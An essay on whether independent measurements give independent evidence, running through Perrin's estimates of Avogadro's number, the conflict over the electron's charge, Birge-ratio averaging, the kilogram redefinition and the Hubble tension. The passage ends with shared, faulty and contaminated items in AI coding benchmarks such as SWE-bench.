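Hudson and his critics both cite Jean Perrin, the French physicist who persuaded most of the remaining sceptics that atoms exist. Perrin's 1913 book *Les Atomes* listed thirteen estimates of *Avogadro's number*, N, the number of molecules in a mole of any substance. A mole is the amount whose mass in grams equals the substance's molecular mass, such as 18 grams of water or 32 grams of oxygen. The International System of Units has defined N as exactly 6.02214076 × 10²³ since 2019.

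*Evident atoms* (Bigg, 2008) describes a long dispute among chemists over whether atoms were real objects or useful fictions. Chemical formulas could not settle the dispute because they depend only on ratios. *Experimental criteria for accessing reality* (Chen and Hricko) quotes Perrin's remark that the formulas would stay the same if every atom were a thousand or a billion times smaller. Shrinking the atoms without limit would make matter continuous and Avogadro's number infinite.

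Other phenomena do depend on N. If there were fewer molecules in a mole, they would jostle a suspended speck more violently and scatter more sunlight in the sky, and each ion in a solution would carry a larger electric charge. So if matter consists of molecules, experiments on specks, sunlight and electricity should all give the same N. If it doesn't, there is no obvious reason for the values to match.

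### Three experiments with grains of resin

Perrin started from Brownian movement, the jiggling that Robert Brown had seen in pollen and stone dust. Perrin (1909), in *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire*, reviewed the physicist Léon Gouy's attempts to find an outside cause. The movement continued at night in a country basement, away from traffic, and Gouy could cut the light a thousandfold without affecting it. Neighbouring particles also moved independently, which ruled out currents. The liquid itself therefore seemed to be in constant agitation, but Perrin still needed quantitative evidence to show that the agitation came from the molecules described by the theory of gases.

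His first method used the way particles spread out by height. He prepared tiny, equal-sized grains of gamboge, a yellow resin, suspended them in water and counted them at different levels under a microscope. He assumed that a grain has the same average kinetic energy as a molecule at the same temperature, despite being far heavier. Gravity pulls the grains down while the jostling spreads them upwards, so their number falls with height h in the same way as the density of air:

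number at height h ÷ number at the bottom = exp[−Nwh ÷ (RT)]

Here w is the weight of a grain minus the buoyancy of the water, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. In round figures close to those for one of Perrin's emulsions, w was 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ newtons and the number of grains halved every 30 micrometres. At 20 °C, RT is about 2,437 joules per mole, so

N = 2,437 × 0.693 ÷ (8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ × 3 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 7.0 × 10²³

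where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Air at a constant temperature takes about 6 kilometres to halve in density, 200 million times as far. On Perrin's assumption, a grain in water therefore weighs 200 million times as much as an air molecule.

Coko reports in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* that by October 1908 Perrin had taken 16,000 readings and obtained 70.5 × 10²² for Avogadro's number. The result depends on the cube of the grains' radius, and Perrin measured the radius in three ways. One used *Stokes's law*, a formula for the drag on a small sphere moving slowly through a fluid. Critics doubted that the law held for such small grains, so he checked it against the other two methods.

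The second method used a formula that Albert Einstein had published in 1905 for how far a grain wanders. If X² is the average squared displacement along one direction in a time t, then

X² = RTt ÷ (3πaζN)

where a is the grain's radius and ζ (the Greek letter zeta) is the liquid's viscosity. The formula avoids the grain's actual speed, which nobody could measure because the grain changes direction too often. Its derivation relies on Stokes's law.

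Coko recounts that the first tests, by The Svedberg in Sweden, Max Seddig in Germany and Victor Henri in France, all failed to verify the formula, and Henri concluded that it did not apply to his particles. Perrin suspected that Einstein had made an unjustified assumption. But when he and his students measured about 3,000 displacements, using grains of accurately known radius, they again obtained 70.5 × 10²². Perrin had expected a mismatch, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the agreement. Later experiments, in which the mass of the grains varied by a factor of 70,000 and the viscosity by a factor of 125, gave values from 55 to 72 × 10²².

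For the third method, Perrin watched larger spheres of mastic, another resin, turn as they were jostled. Einstein had also derived a formula for the average squared angle of rotation about an axis, A²:

A² = RTt ÷ (4πa³ζN)

This gave 65 × 10²². Perrin's main aim was to test whether a grain's energy of rotation equals its energy of translation, as Einstein's formula requires.

### The thirteen values

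Perrin's book combined these results with estimates from other phenomena:

| Phenomenon | N (× 10²²) | Difference from today's value | Shared with other rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 62 | +3% | No major input |
| Height distribution of grains | 68.3 | +13% | Equal-energy assumption, methods of sizing grains |
| Displacement of grains | 68.8 | +14% | The same, and Stokes's law |
| Rotation of grains | 65 | +8% | The same, with a related drag law |
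| Diffusion of grains | 69 | +15% | The same, and Stokes's law |
| Critical opalescence (cloudiness in a fluid near its critical point) | 75 | +25% | Theory of density fluctuations |
| Blue of the sky | 60 (?) | −0.4% | Theory of density fluctuations |
| Spectrum of a hot black body | 64 | +6% | No major input |
| Charged spheres in a gas | 68 | +13% | Stokes's law |
| Radioactivity: charge of alpha particles | 62.5 | +4% | Method of counting alpha particles |
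| Radioactivity: helium produced | 64 | +6% | Alpha-particle count |
| Radioactivity: radium lost | 71 | +18% | Alpha-particle count |
| Radioactivity: energy released | 60 | −0.4% | Alpha-particle count |

The question mark is Perrin's. The values range from 60 to 75, and their average is 66.0, nearly 10% above today's 60.2. If the thirteen errors were independent, the standard error of the average, estimated from the scatter, would be about 1.2. The actual error is 4.6 times that, so averaging the list would have given a wrong value for N with too small an error estimate.

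The radioactivity rows show how dependence can arise. Radium emits alpha particles, which are helium nuclei, as it decays. In all four calculations, N is proportional to a count of these particles, so missing one particle in twenty would lower all four values by 5%. Three used Ernest Rutherford's figure of 34 billion particles per second from a gram of radium, although for helium Perrin also used a separate experiment with polonium. The modern figure is about 36.6 billion, so the shared count was about 7% too low. The estimate from the loss of radium still came out 18% too high, because the decay rate in that calculation was about 20% too low.

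The Brownian rows share their methods of sizing the grains, but a wrong radius can't explain most of the excess in their values of N. If Perrin's radius were 4% too small, N would be about 13% too high from the height distribution, which depends on the cube of the radius, but only 4% too high from the displacements. His values from the two methods are 13% and 14% too high. An error in the assumption that the grains have the same energy as the molecules would fit better. If the grains had 12% less energy, both values would be about 14% too high. Later work has confirmed that the energies are equal, so some other error must have caused the excess, but the Brownian experiments alone could not have ruled out unequal energies.

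If we take one of the thirteen estimates as the value of Avogadro's number, we can compare the other twelve with it, and any of them could have conflicted. Grouping the estimates by what they share gives six groups: gas viscosity, the Brownian experiments, density fluctuations, black-body radiation, charged spheres and radioactivity. That leaves five separate checks, or four if we distrust Stokes's law enough to combine the charged spheres with the Brownian experiments, which also rely on it.

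The averages of the six groups range from 62 to 68, and all are too high. This could be partly chance. Perrin already had a value near 68 when he compiled the list, which may also have influenced which results he chose, but we can't tell from the averages whether it did.

Five checks are still a lot when the results could have differed enormously. Suppose, for illustration, that without molecules each calculation could have given any value within a hundredfold range, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The other five groups would all fall within 10% of the first about once in 6 million cases. An overall error of 10% hardly affects this comparison, because matter would still be made of molecules if N were 66 instead of 60. The agreement was therefore much better evidence for molecules than for the exact value of N.

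### A common cause and its rivals

The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued in 1984 that the estimates agreed because of a common cause, the existence of molecules. Without molecules, he reasoned, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for such different experiments to give the same number. This argument works well between the six groups, since it's hard to see what else would make an estimate from counting resin grains under a microscope agree with one from the spectrum of a furnace. It works less well within the radioactivity group, where the shared alpha-particle count is another common cause of the agreement, so the argument depends on grouping the estimates first.

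The philosopher Nancy Cartwright thought that Perrin inferred the most probable cause. According to Mayo (1986), she distinguished theoretical explanations, which we can judge only by how well they explain, from causal ones, which we can also test with controlled experiments. Peter Achinstein likewise valued ruling out other causes of Brownian movement before considering N. Both accounts fit Gouy's work with light and vibrations, which supported the existence of molecules before there was any agreement on N to explain.

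Deborah Mayo holds that Perrin put the molecular explanation of Brownian movement through a severe test. The displacement experiments support her view, since Henri's contrary result shows that Einstein's formula could have failed. But a severe test of how grains move does not by itself show that the particles pushing them are the molecules of chemistry. To show that, Perrin also needed his value for Avogadro's number to match estimates from gases and other phenomena.

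Stathis Psillos puts the argument in Bayesian form, as Chen and Hricko describe. Let p be the probability of the atomic hypothesis before the measurements. Let f be the probability of the measured N if the hypothesis is false, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is true. Then

probability afterwards = p ÷ [p + (1 − p)f]

With p = 0.1 and f = 1/1,000, the result is about 0.99. Psillos thinks that ruling out other causes of Brownian movement made p reasonably large, and that the agreement made f very small.

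The atomic hypothesis predicts that later estimates will match earlier ones, but it doesn't predict 6 × 10²³ on its own. So f has to be calculated from that agreement, and counting thirteen independent matches would make it far too small. Even five checks could still give a small f, unless a rival theory also predicted the agreement.

### Did one method do the work?

Hudson interprets Perrin as trusting the height distribution most and using it to calibrate the other methods. Perrin's own statements give this some support. In his Nobel lecture, he described the displacement and rotation experiments as a check on whether Einstein's formulas gave "the value already found". He also considered the height method direct and capable of unlimited precision.

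But Perrin had relied on agreement even for the height method. In early 1908 he compared the energy of his grains with the molecular energy that the theory of gases implied, and found them nearly equal. Coko argues that Perrin used this match to justify both the result and the assumptions behind it, including equal energies and Stokes's law. No single experiment could have tested all of those assumptions.

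The table also shows why it is risky to calibrate against one favoured method. Perrin's preferred value was 13% too high, while the nine estimates that didn't use Brownian grains averaged 65.2, about 8% too high. Adjusting the black-body result to match the height distribution would have doubled its error. Hudson may be right about part of what Perrin did, but the agreement was also a check on Perrin's best method, and by 1913 some of the other results already gave reason to doubt it.

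Smith and Seth (2020), in *Brownian motion and molecular reality*, make that doubt central. They accept that Perrin measured the average kinetic energy of his grains, but point out that he presupposed it was the same for molecules. According to Smith and Seth, this became increasingly questionable between 1908 and 1913, as experiments with alpha particles, ionisation and black-body radiation gave significantly lower molecular values. (Perrin's table gives N rather than energy, and the lower N is, the more energy each molecule has.)

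The early estimates also agreed only loosely. In 1908, values of N calculated from the charge of the electron ranged from 43 to 96 × 10²², so Perrin's 70.5 fitted easily. Better measurements later brought several other estimates down to between 60 and 64 while his stayed near 68, which began to reveal a conflict that the earlier uncertainties had hidden.

*Implications for Molecular-Kinetic Theory* (2020), a chapter of Smith and Seth's book, examines what Perrin's findings show without assuming that grains and molecules have equal energies. It discusses how grains resemble gas molecules in the way they thin out with height and diffuse. Smith and Seth are right that all four Brownian methods depend on the assumption, so agreement among them could not test it. Comparing their values with those from the other five groups does test it, because an energy gap between grains and molecules would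 shift only the Brownian values. If the black-body value of 64 is accurate, comparison with it limits the gap to about 6%. A gap of that size would matter in an exact measurement, but it is far too small to suggest that molecules don't exist.

Coko argues that agreement between several determinations was essential to Perrin's case. He says the agreement was persuasive partly because the numbers were precise and came from different phenomena, separate theoretical assumptions and researchers who didn't know each other's results. His account of the sequence of experiments is the best reason to reject the idea that Perrin merely added more values to one he already trusted. Henri's failure threatened the molecular explanation, and the later match on displacement removed that threat.

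However, Coko's claim that the thirteen determinations were theoretically independent is not true of all of them, and the claim that none was discordant is too generous. Perrin's table has no error bars, so a reader can't tell whether 60 and 75 agree. Coko's case is stronger for the six groups than for all thirteen values.

### How much of atomic theory did Perrin establish?

Van Fraassen (2008) argues in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers* that the usual story distorts both Perrin's work and its significance. In his view, Perrin gave Avogadro's number, N, an empirical grounding by tying this theoretical quantity to measurements that could determine its value. Van Fraassen holds that Perrin neither set out to prove that molecules are real nor proved it.

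The claim about Perrin's aims is hard to reconcile with what he wrote. In 1908 he said he wanted to prove that molecular agitation was the sole cause of Brownian movement, and his 1909 memoir has a section called "Molecular reality". The claim about what he established is harder to dismiss. Perrin himself observed that N could be eliminated from his thirteen equations, leaving twelve that relate only observable quantities. One could then use the light from a furnace to predict how fast grains of resin diffuse, without mentioning molecules.

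Perrin replied that nobody would have found those twelve laws without thinking about molecules. A sceptic could accept that the theory was useful in this way and still suspend judgement about whether molecules exist. As with Lange's example of light quanta, the measurements cannot rule out that matter only behaves as if it were made of molecules, so whether to believe in molecules depends on how plausible that alternative seemed before the measurements.

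Chen and Hricko defend a more limited realism. They think Perrin showed that atoms and molecules exist as unobservable, separate particles, because he determined how many there are in a given amount of matter. Something that comes in separate pieces can be counted, and nobody managed to count particles of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning materials released. Chen and Hricko say Perrin also confirmed Avogadro's hypothesis that equal volumes of gas at the same temperature and pressure contain equal numbers of molecules. But they deny that he confirmed the kinetic theory of gases or Einstein's model, because he used both to calculate Avogadro's number.

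The limited conclusion seems right, but the argument for it relies too much on obtaining a count, since a mistaken theory can also produce one. Perrin's count was convincing because other methods could have contradicted it. For the same reason, a value of N calculated using a theory can still test that theory. Henri's measurements counted against Einstein's formula, so Perrin's more successful ones could support it.

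Alan Chalmers avoids this problem by dividing the theory into separate claims. He considers the kinetic theory strictly false but most of its claims roughly correct, because such varied evidence would be very unlikely to match the predictions of a badly wrong theory. Chen and Hricko see a tension between these statements, but Chalmers can resolve it by saying which claims he means. The height and displacement experiments support the claim that average energy depends little, if at all, on a particle's mass. They provide no evidence about whether all atoms of an element are identical. Perrin also assumed this in his book, but it is false because elements have isotopes, which are atoms with different masses.

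## What should be concluded when independent measurements disagree?

Perrin's thirteen estimates of Avogadro's number were too rough to clearly conflict. More precise estimates can conflict, as measurements of the electron's charge, *e*, did in the 1930s.

### Oil drops and crystals

Robert Millikan (1913), in *On the Elementary Electrical Charge and the Avogadro Constant*, timed charged oil drops as they fell through air and then rose in an electric field. Each drop's speeds gave its charge, which was always a multiple of one smallest unit. His results for 58 drops agreed so well that their scatter alone implied an uncertainty of about one part in 3,000. (The scatter was somewhat flattering. According to Jeng, in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, Millikan's notebooks show that he left out other drops, a few of them because their charges were too far from what he expected.)

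Millikan knew that an uncertainty of one part in 3,000 was too small, because every drop's charge depended on the same four constants: the viscosity of air, the distance between the plates, the voltage calibration and the distance over which he timed the drops. He allowed for an error of up to 0.1% in each and reported the electron's charge as (4.774 ± 0.009) × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units.

The viscosity of air needed the most care. It determines the drag on a falling drop, and the calculated charge varies as its 3/2 power, so a 0.4% error in the viscosity shifts every drop's charge by 0.6%. Millikan therefore compared five viscosity measurements, each made by a different method, and all were within one part in 1,000 of their average. He also compared his value of *e* with results from counting alpha particles, Brownian movement and heat radiation. Their averages agreed with his, but he put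 the uncertainty of these methods at about 3%, so they could not have revealed a 0.6% error.

A sufficiently precise second method of measuring *e* came later, and it did not depend on the viscosity of air. *Introduction to the constants for nonexperts*, from the US standards institute NIST, explains that physicists used X-rays to measure the spacing of atoms in a crystal. Combined with the crystal's density and molecular weight, this spacing gives Avogadro's number, N. Electrolysis gives F, the magnitude of the charge on a mole of electrons, and dividing F by N gives *e*.

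The X-ray method gave 4.8021 ± 0.0009. Millikan's final value, from 1917, was 4.774 ± 0.002 as NIST quotes it. The gap of 0.0281 is 0.6% of the charge and about 13 times the combined uncertainty. In the late 1930s physicists traced most of the gap to Millikan's value for the viscosity of air. His final viscosity figure relied almost entirely on a measurement by one of his students, who had made a subtle experimental error. When physicists recalculated the charge from Millikan's data with a corrected viscosity, the result agreed with the X-ray value.

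This disagreement was resolved about as well as any can be. Physicists could explain it by a single fault, which they could check without using either value of *e*, and the error from that fault had the right direction and size to account for the difference.

The five viscosity measurements of 1913 are less reassuring. Millikan's charge would match the modern value of 4.8032 if the viscosity were about 0.4% higher than the average he adopted. All five results were below that higher value, and their average was too low by roughly ten times the standard error implied by their scatter. Part of the reason may be how Millikan chose them. He used what he considered the best result from each method and excluded several German results that were about 1.3% higher. He had physical reasons for excluding them, including the very narrow tubes used in those experiments, and they were further from the true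 value than his own. But selecting one result per method can make the methods seem to agree better than they do.

### Averaging results that conflict

Suppose a metrologist in the early 1930s had the two values of *e* and no idea which was wrong. The usual starting point is a *weighted mean*, in which each result's weight is 1 divided by the square of its uncertainty:

weighted mean = (x₁/u₁² + x₂/u₂²) ÷ (1/u₁² + 1/u₂²)

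Its uncertainty is 1 ÷ √(1/u₁² + 1/u₂²). Here the mean is 4.7974 ± 0.0008. To test whether the results are consistent, the metrologist calculates chi-squared from their distances to the mean, which gives 164 on one degree of freedom. The *Birge ratio*, named after the American physicist Raymond Birge, is

R = √(chi-squared ÷ degrees of freedom)

It should be near 1 if the stated uncertainties are right. In this case it is 12.8.

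Birge's remedy multiplies every uncertainty by R, which brings chi-squared down to its expected value. The mean stays at 4.7974, but its uncertainty grows to 0.0105. *A simple tool for weighted averaging of inconsistent data sets* (2024) describes the Birge ratio as a pillar of the methods used by the Particle Data Group and by CODATA, the international committee that recommends values for the fundamental constants. The Particle Data Group calls its version a *scale factor* and uses it only to enlarge uncertainties. *Averaging Results with Theoretical Uncertainties* (2008) adopts a similar rule for pairs of measurements, enlarging the uncertainties whenever chi-squared exceeds 1. Chi-squared exceeds 1 by chance for about 32% of pairs that have nothing wrong with them.

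The method assumes that every uncertainty is too small by the same factor, as *Bayesian model selection* (2021) points out. For the electron, that would make the real uncertainty of the X-ray result 0.0115, although it was only 0.0011 from the modern value. A metrologist could instead add the same extra variance to each result, on the view that every experiment has some unknown error of similar size. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019) uses the name "dark uncertainty" for errors that the stated uncertainties leave out. Adding just enough variance to bring chi-squared down to 1 moves the mean as well:

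| Treatment of the two results | Value of *e* (10⁻¹⁰ esu) | Uncertainty | Distance from the modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean, uncertainties as stated | 4.7974 | 0.0008 | 7 uncertainties |
| Both uncertainties multiplied by 12.8 | 4.7974 | 0.0105 | 0.6 |
| Same variance added to both | 4.788 | 0.014 | 1.1 |
| X-ray result alone | 4.8021 | 0.0009 | 1.2 |

Both kinds of inflation put the modern value within the expected range. But they lose most of the precision of the better experiment, and neither helps to identify the fault. Koch notes that the scale factor also varies by chance, because it depends on the random scatter of the results.

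Inflating the stated uncertainties is more defensible when nobody can find the cause of a disagreement. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* gives a Birge ratio of 3.6 for 16 measurements of the gravitational constant, which corresponds to a chi-squared of about 194 on 15 degrees of freedom. Someone who needs a value for the constant today has to average those results, and their stated uncertainties are plainly too small.

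Experimenters could avoid such conflicts by quoting larger uncertainties from the start. In *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, Grégis (2019) finds that physicists disagree about whether the evaluation of uncertainties should favour safety over precision. Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge is a good argument for precision. If he had reported ±0.03 to be safe, his value would have agreed with the X-ray result, and physicists would have had much less reason to re-examine the viscosity of air. According to Isaac's *Escape from Zanzibar*, international guidance on measurement also rejects adding a large arbitrary allowance for unknown errors. It calls for listing each source of uncertainty separately, so that others can revise one item later.

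### How often are published uncertainties too small?

Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, observed that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their values almost always differed by a large multiple of their estimated errors. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, found a consistent bias towards underestimating the errors in past measurements and recommended values. They compared it with the overconfidence that psychologists find when people judge uncertain quantities.

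A later and much larger survey shows how often this matters. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and compared every pair of results for the same quantity, dividing each difference by the pair's combined uncertainty:

| Share of pairs that differ by more than | 2 uncertainties | 3 uncertainties | 5 uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% |
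| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% |
| Expected from a bell curve | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |

For the constants, 95% of the differences fall within 7.2 combined uncertainties, compared with 1.96 for a bell curve. A gap of three combined uncertainties between two published values of a constant is therefore much weaker evidence of new physics than the usual formula implies, because ordinary mistakes produce gaps of that size fairly often. Bailey tried to exclude obviously dependent measurements, but he expects many correlations remain, so the true errors may be even larger.

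### The pull of the accepted value

Results can agree too closely when experimenters know what answer to expect. Jeng notes one exception to Henrion and Fischhoff's finding, a ratio between two versions of the ohm that should equal exactly 1 if all the calibrations are right. Given their stated errors, the results had only a 1 in 200 chance of clustering so tightly around 1.

Different methods can agree on a wrong value, as early measurements of the speed of light did. Isaac describes a measurement published in 1935, using a rotating mirror and nearly 3,000 observations, that gave 299,774 kilometres per second. Experiments with a different technique gave 299,771 in 1937 and 1940 and 299,776 in 1941. Birge recommended 299,776 ± 4. The modern value is 299,792.458, which is higher than Birge's by about four times his stated uncertainty.

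Looking back in 1957, Birge noted that eight results, from six investigators using four completely different methods, had agreed with one another about twice as well as expected from their errors. He blamed investigators who stop looking for faults once their result is close to the accepted value.

This can spoil a correct reading. Suppose an apparatus has one fault that adds 16 kilometres per second and another that subtracts 16. The faults cancel, so the first reading is correct, at 299,792. The experimenter expects 299,776, so she looks for a fault that makes the reading too high. She finds the first fault, corrects it, gets 299,776 and publishes, leaving the second fault in place. Her correction was justified, but the order in which she looked for faults made the result worse.

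The accepted value for the speed of light, Birge's, first failed in practice during the Second World War, when British engineers using radio signals to locate aircraft found that it produced systematic errors in distance. A higher value removed most of these errors. More precise laboratory and radar measurements between 1947 and 1950 then settled near the modern figure.

The blog post *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) tabulates published values and finds little support for the slow rise that the physicist Richard Feynman described. Feynman said that each measurement after Millikan's was a little higher than the last because Millikan's value biased later ones. This is the best-known story of an early result biasing later measurements, but it may be the weakest. A 1928 X-ray result was close to Millikan's, but by 1931 another had reached roughly the modern value.

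*Blind analysis* is a way to remove this pull. The analysts add a secret random number to their data, settle all their corrections and checks, and only then subtract it. Jeng describes how a group led by William Fairbank measured the charges on small niobium spheres and found about −1/3, 0 and +1/3 of the electron's charge, which is what isolated quarks would produce. When the group repeated its calculations blind, it got 0.19 and 0.25, which matched no major theory.

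*Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) warns that blinding can severely hamper the search for systematic errors and prevent physicists from studying unexpected events in the hidden part of the data. The paper also questions how much bias there is to remove. In the histories of four quantities, new results fitted the earlier averages about twice as well as today's values, as measured by chi-squared. But the big jumps in the measured values coincided with large improvements in accuracy, so the older results may have agreed because they shared the faults of an older technique, rather than because of bias.

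Blinding also does not protect against a fault in the apparatus. Two of Millikan's five viscosity measurements came from researchers who did not know each other's results, and both were still too low.

### How metrologists redefined the kilogram

Metrologists decided in advance how closely measurements of the Planck constant, h, which relates a photon's energy to its frequency, needed to agree. They wanted to define the kilogram by fixing the value of h, replacing the metal cylinder near Paris that had defined it since 1889. A wrong value would have made all new mass measurements slightly inconsistent with older ones.

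They had two very different ways to measure it. A *Kibble balance* supports a known mass with the magnetic force on a coil carrying a current. The operator then moves the coil through the same magnetic field at a measured speed and records the voltage this generates. Combining the two steps eliminates the strength of the field and the length of the wire, and leaves

mass × gravitational acceleration × speed = voltage × current

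Quantum effects link the electrical units on the right to h, so a known mass gives a value for h.

The other method counts the atoms in a nearly perfect sphere of silicon-28. The atoms form a regular lattice of small cubes with eight atoms to a cube, so the count is eight times the volume of the sphere divided by the volume of one cube. X-ray measurements give the size of the cube, as they did in the work on the electron's charge. Dividing the sphere's mass by the count gives the mass of one atom, which physicists convert to h using other constants that they know more precisely.

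In 2013 the international committee for mass standards required at least three independent experiments, including both methods, to give consistent values of h with relative uncertainties of no more than 5 parts in 100 million. At least one had to reach 2 parts in 100 million. The committee also required the laboratories' mass standards to be checked as directly as possible against the Paris cylinder. Both methods start from a known mass, so comparing their results could not expose an error in that mass's calibration.

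By 2017, measurements of the Planck constant, h, were more than sufficient in number and precision, but only fairly consistent. In units of 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, a Canadian Kibble balance gave 6.626070133, an American one gave 6.626069934, and the latest silicon result was equivalent to 6.626070404. Their uncertainties were between 9 and 13 parts in a billion, but the American and silicon values differed by 71 parts in a billion, about four times their combined uncertainty. Because of such disagreement, CODATA multiplied the uncertainties of all eight results in its analysis by 1.7 and obtained 6.626070150 ± 0.000000069. Since May 2019, h has been defined as exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

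*Model selection in the average of inconsistent data* (2020) finds a chi-squared of 85.69 on 16 degrees of freedom and a Birge ratio of 2.31 for a larger set of 17 measured values. So the measurements were never fully consistent by the usual test. Fixing the value of h was still reasonable, because 71 parts in a billion is only 71 micrograms in a kilogram, and the two most discrepant results were on opposite sides of the chosen value. Now that h is exact, the disagreement shows up as different masses for the same object when laboratories realise the kilogram with different equipment, so they coordinate through an agreed consensus value.

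### The Hubble constant

Disagreement is harder to interpret when one of the methods depends on a theory that may be wrong. In *The physicists philosophy of physics*, Peebles (2024) treats comparing different measurements of a constant as a test of the theories used to interpret them. The most prominent current example of such a disagreement is over the Hubble constant, the universe's present expansion rate.

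One approach measures how fast galaxies recede and how far away they are. *A Review on Resolving the Hubble Tension via Late-Universe Physics* (2026) describes the usual three-rung *distance ladder*. Geometry gives the distances to a few nearby objects, called anchors. These distances calibrate the brightness of pulsating stars called Cepheids, which then calibrate a type of exploding star bright enough to see much farther away. The review quotes a ladder value of 73.17 ± 0.86.

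Astronomers have since combined many such routes. *The Local Distance Network* (2025) reports a Hubble constant with an uncertainty of 1.09%, and *Distance-Ladder Measurements of the Hubble Constant* (2026) gives the value as 73.50 ± 0.81. This value agrees closely with most earlier direct measurements, but the agreement is a weak independent check because many of those measurements are part of the network. The network is more useful for comparing routes that use different anchors or different kinds of star.

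The other main approach uses the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. Sound waves in the early universe left a pattern of spots in it. Physicists use the standard cosmological model to calculate the pattern's real size, then compare that with its apparent size on the sky to work out today's expansion rate. *The Local Distance Network* quotes 67.24 ± 0.35 from this method. The two values differ by 6.26, about 7 times their combined uncertainty.

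The Birge method doesn't help here. The weighted mean is 68.2, and multiplying its uncertainty by the Birge ratio of 7.1 gives ±2.3. That range includes the microwave value but not the local one, only because the microwave result has the smaller stated uncertainty. If the standard model is wrong, the microwave result's stated uncertainty doesn't cover the resulting error.

Error in the local measurements could close the gap only if all the distances were about 9% greater than measured, far more than the stated uncertainty of 1.1%. If three anchors carried equal weight and only one was wrong, its error would have to be about 28%, which would put it badly in conflict with the other two. An error common to all the routes is harder to rule out. *Distance-Ladder Measurements of the Hubble Constant* warns that covariance between the routes could hide a coherent shift, and says that a credible 1%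 result needs distance calibrations checked against each other to about 0.5%.

New physics could instead change the microwave result. If the universe expanded faster than the standard model predicts before the radiation was released, the sound waves had less time to travel and the pattern was smaller. The same observations would then imply a higher Hubble constant today. A related method looks for the imprint of those sound waves in the distribution of galaxies, and in 2025 the DESI galaxy survey used it to obtain about 68.5, close to the microwave value. But both methods normally use the same theory to calculate the size of the pattern, so an error in that theory would affect both, and their agreement does little to rule one out.

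Measurements using gravitational lenses don't depend on either calibration. A massive galaxy can bend the light of a distant quasar into several images, and when the quasar flickers, the images flicker at different times. The delays depend on the distances involved and on how mass is arranged in the galaxy. In 2025 the TDCOSMO collaboration used eight lensed quasars to obtain a Hubble constant of about 72, with an uncertainty of about 4. That is within 1.2 combined uncertainties of the microwave value and closer still to the local one, so it doesn't show which is correct.

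A lens measurement with an uncertainty of 1 would be much more informative. A value near 67 would suggest that the local distance measurements share an error, and one near 73 would suggest that the calculated size of the early pattern is wrong. Astronomers would first have to be sure how mass is arranged in the lensing galaxies, because an error in that arrangement could move the result from one value to the other.

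## Do different benchmarks give independent estimates of an AI model's capability?

Physicists can usually list what two measurements of a constant have in common. This is harder for tests of AI models, which often share questions, software and grading methods.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, or *test items*, with a rule for scoring them. Most of the benchmarks here test *language models*, programs like the ones behind ChatGPT that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its items are short word problems, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches the answer key exactly.

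We estimate a model's ability from the percentage of questions it answers correctly. If a model gets 80% of 500 questions right, chance alone gives the score a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, and four times as many questions would halve that. But the score also depends on where the questions came from, how the model has to answer, what software runs the test and who grades the answers. Adding more questions of the same kind won't reduce the errors from these sources, and two benchmarks can share these errors.

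### Shared items and faulty items

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks, including 7.7% that took all their data from another benchmark. Shared items can raise or lower a model's scores on both benchmarks, depending on whether they happen to suit the model. If two 500-item benchmarks share 250 items and all the items are equally noisy, the errors due to the choice of items have a correlation of 0.5.

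A faulty item usually lowers every model's score. The best-documented cases come from SWE-bench, a programming benchmark released in 2023 with problems from 12 public software projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and its solution is correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. In 2024 the AI company OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Because those 500 problems also appear in the original benchmark, a model's scores on the two versions are not independent estimates.

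OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because one of the company's models did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in at least 59.4% of those audited. Some tests were too narrow. In one case, they required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

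The 59.4% applies only to those difficult problems, and amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so they could improve by only 2.7 points, not 19.

OpenAI recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after auditing SWE-Bench Pro too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, put the figure at 27.4%, and software engineers put it at 34.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

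The best models had scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%, so at least 10 of those points must have come from broken tasks. Tests that check too little can explain some of this, because they let incomplete solutions pass. For 9.4% of the tasks, this was the fault the engineers cited most often. Broken tasks can therefore raise scores as well as lower them.

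SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro also both take their tasks from past changes to real software, with tests that the original developers wrote to check one particular change. Such tests are often too strict for judging someone else's solution. When OpenAI switched from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro, the tasks were different, but many had the same kinds of fault.

### Memorised answers

*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It raises scores, and it can change the ranking of models because some were trained on more of the items than others.

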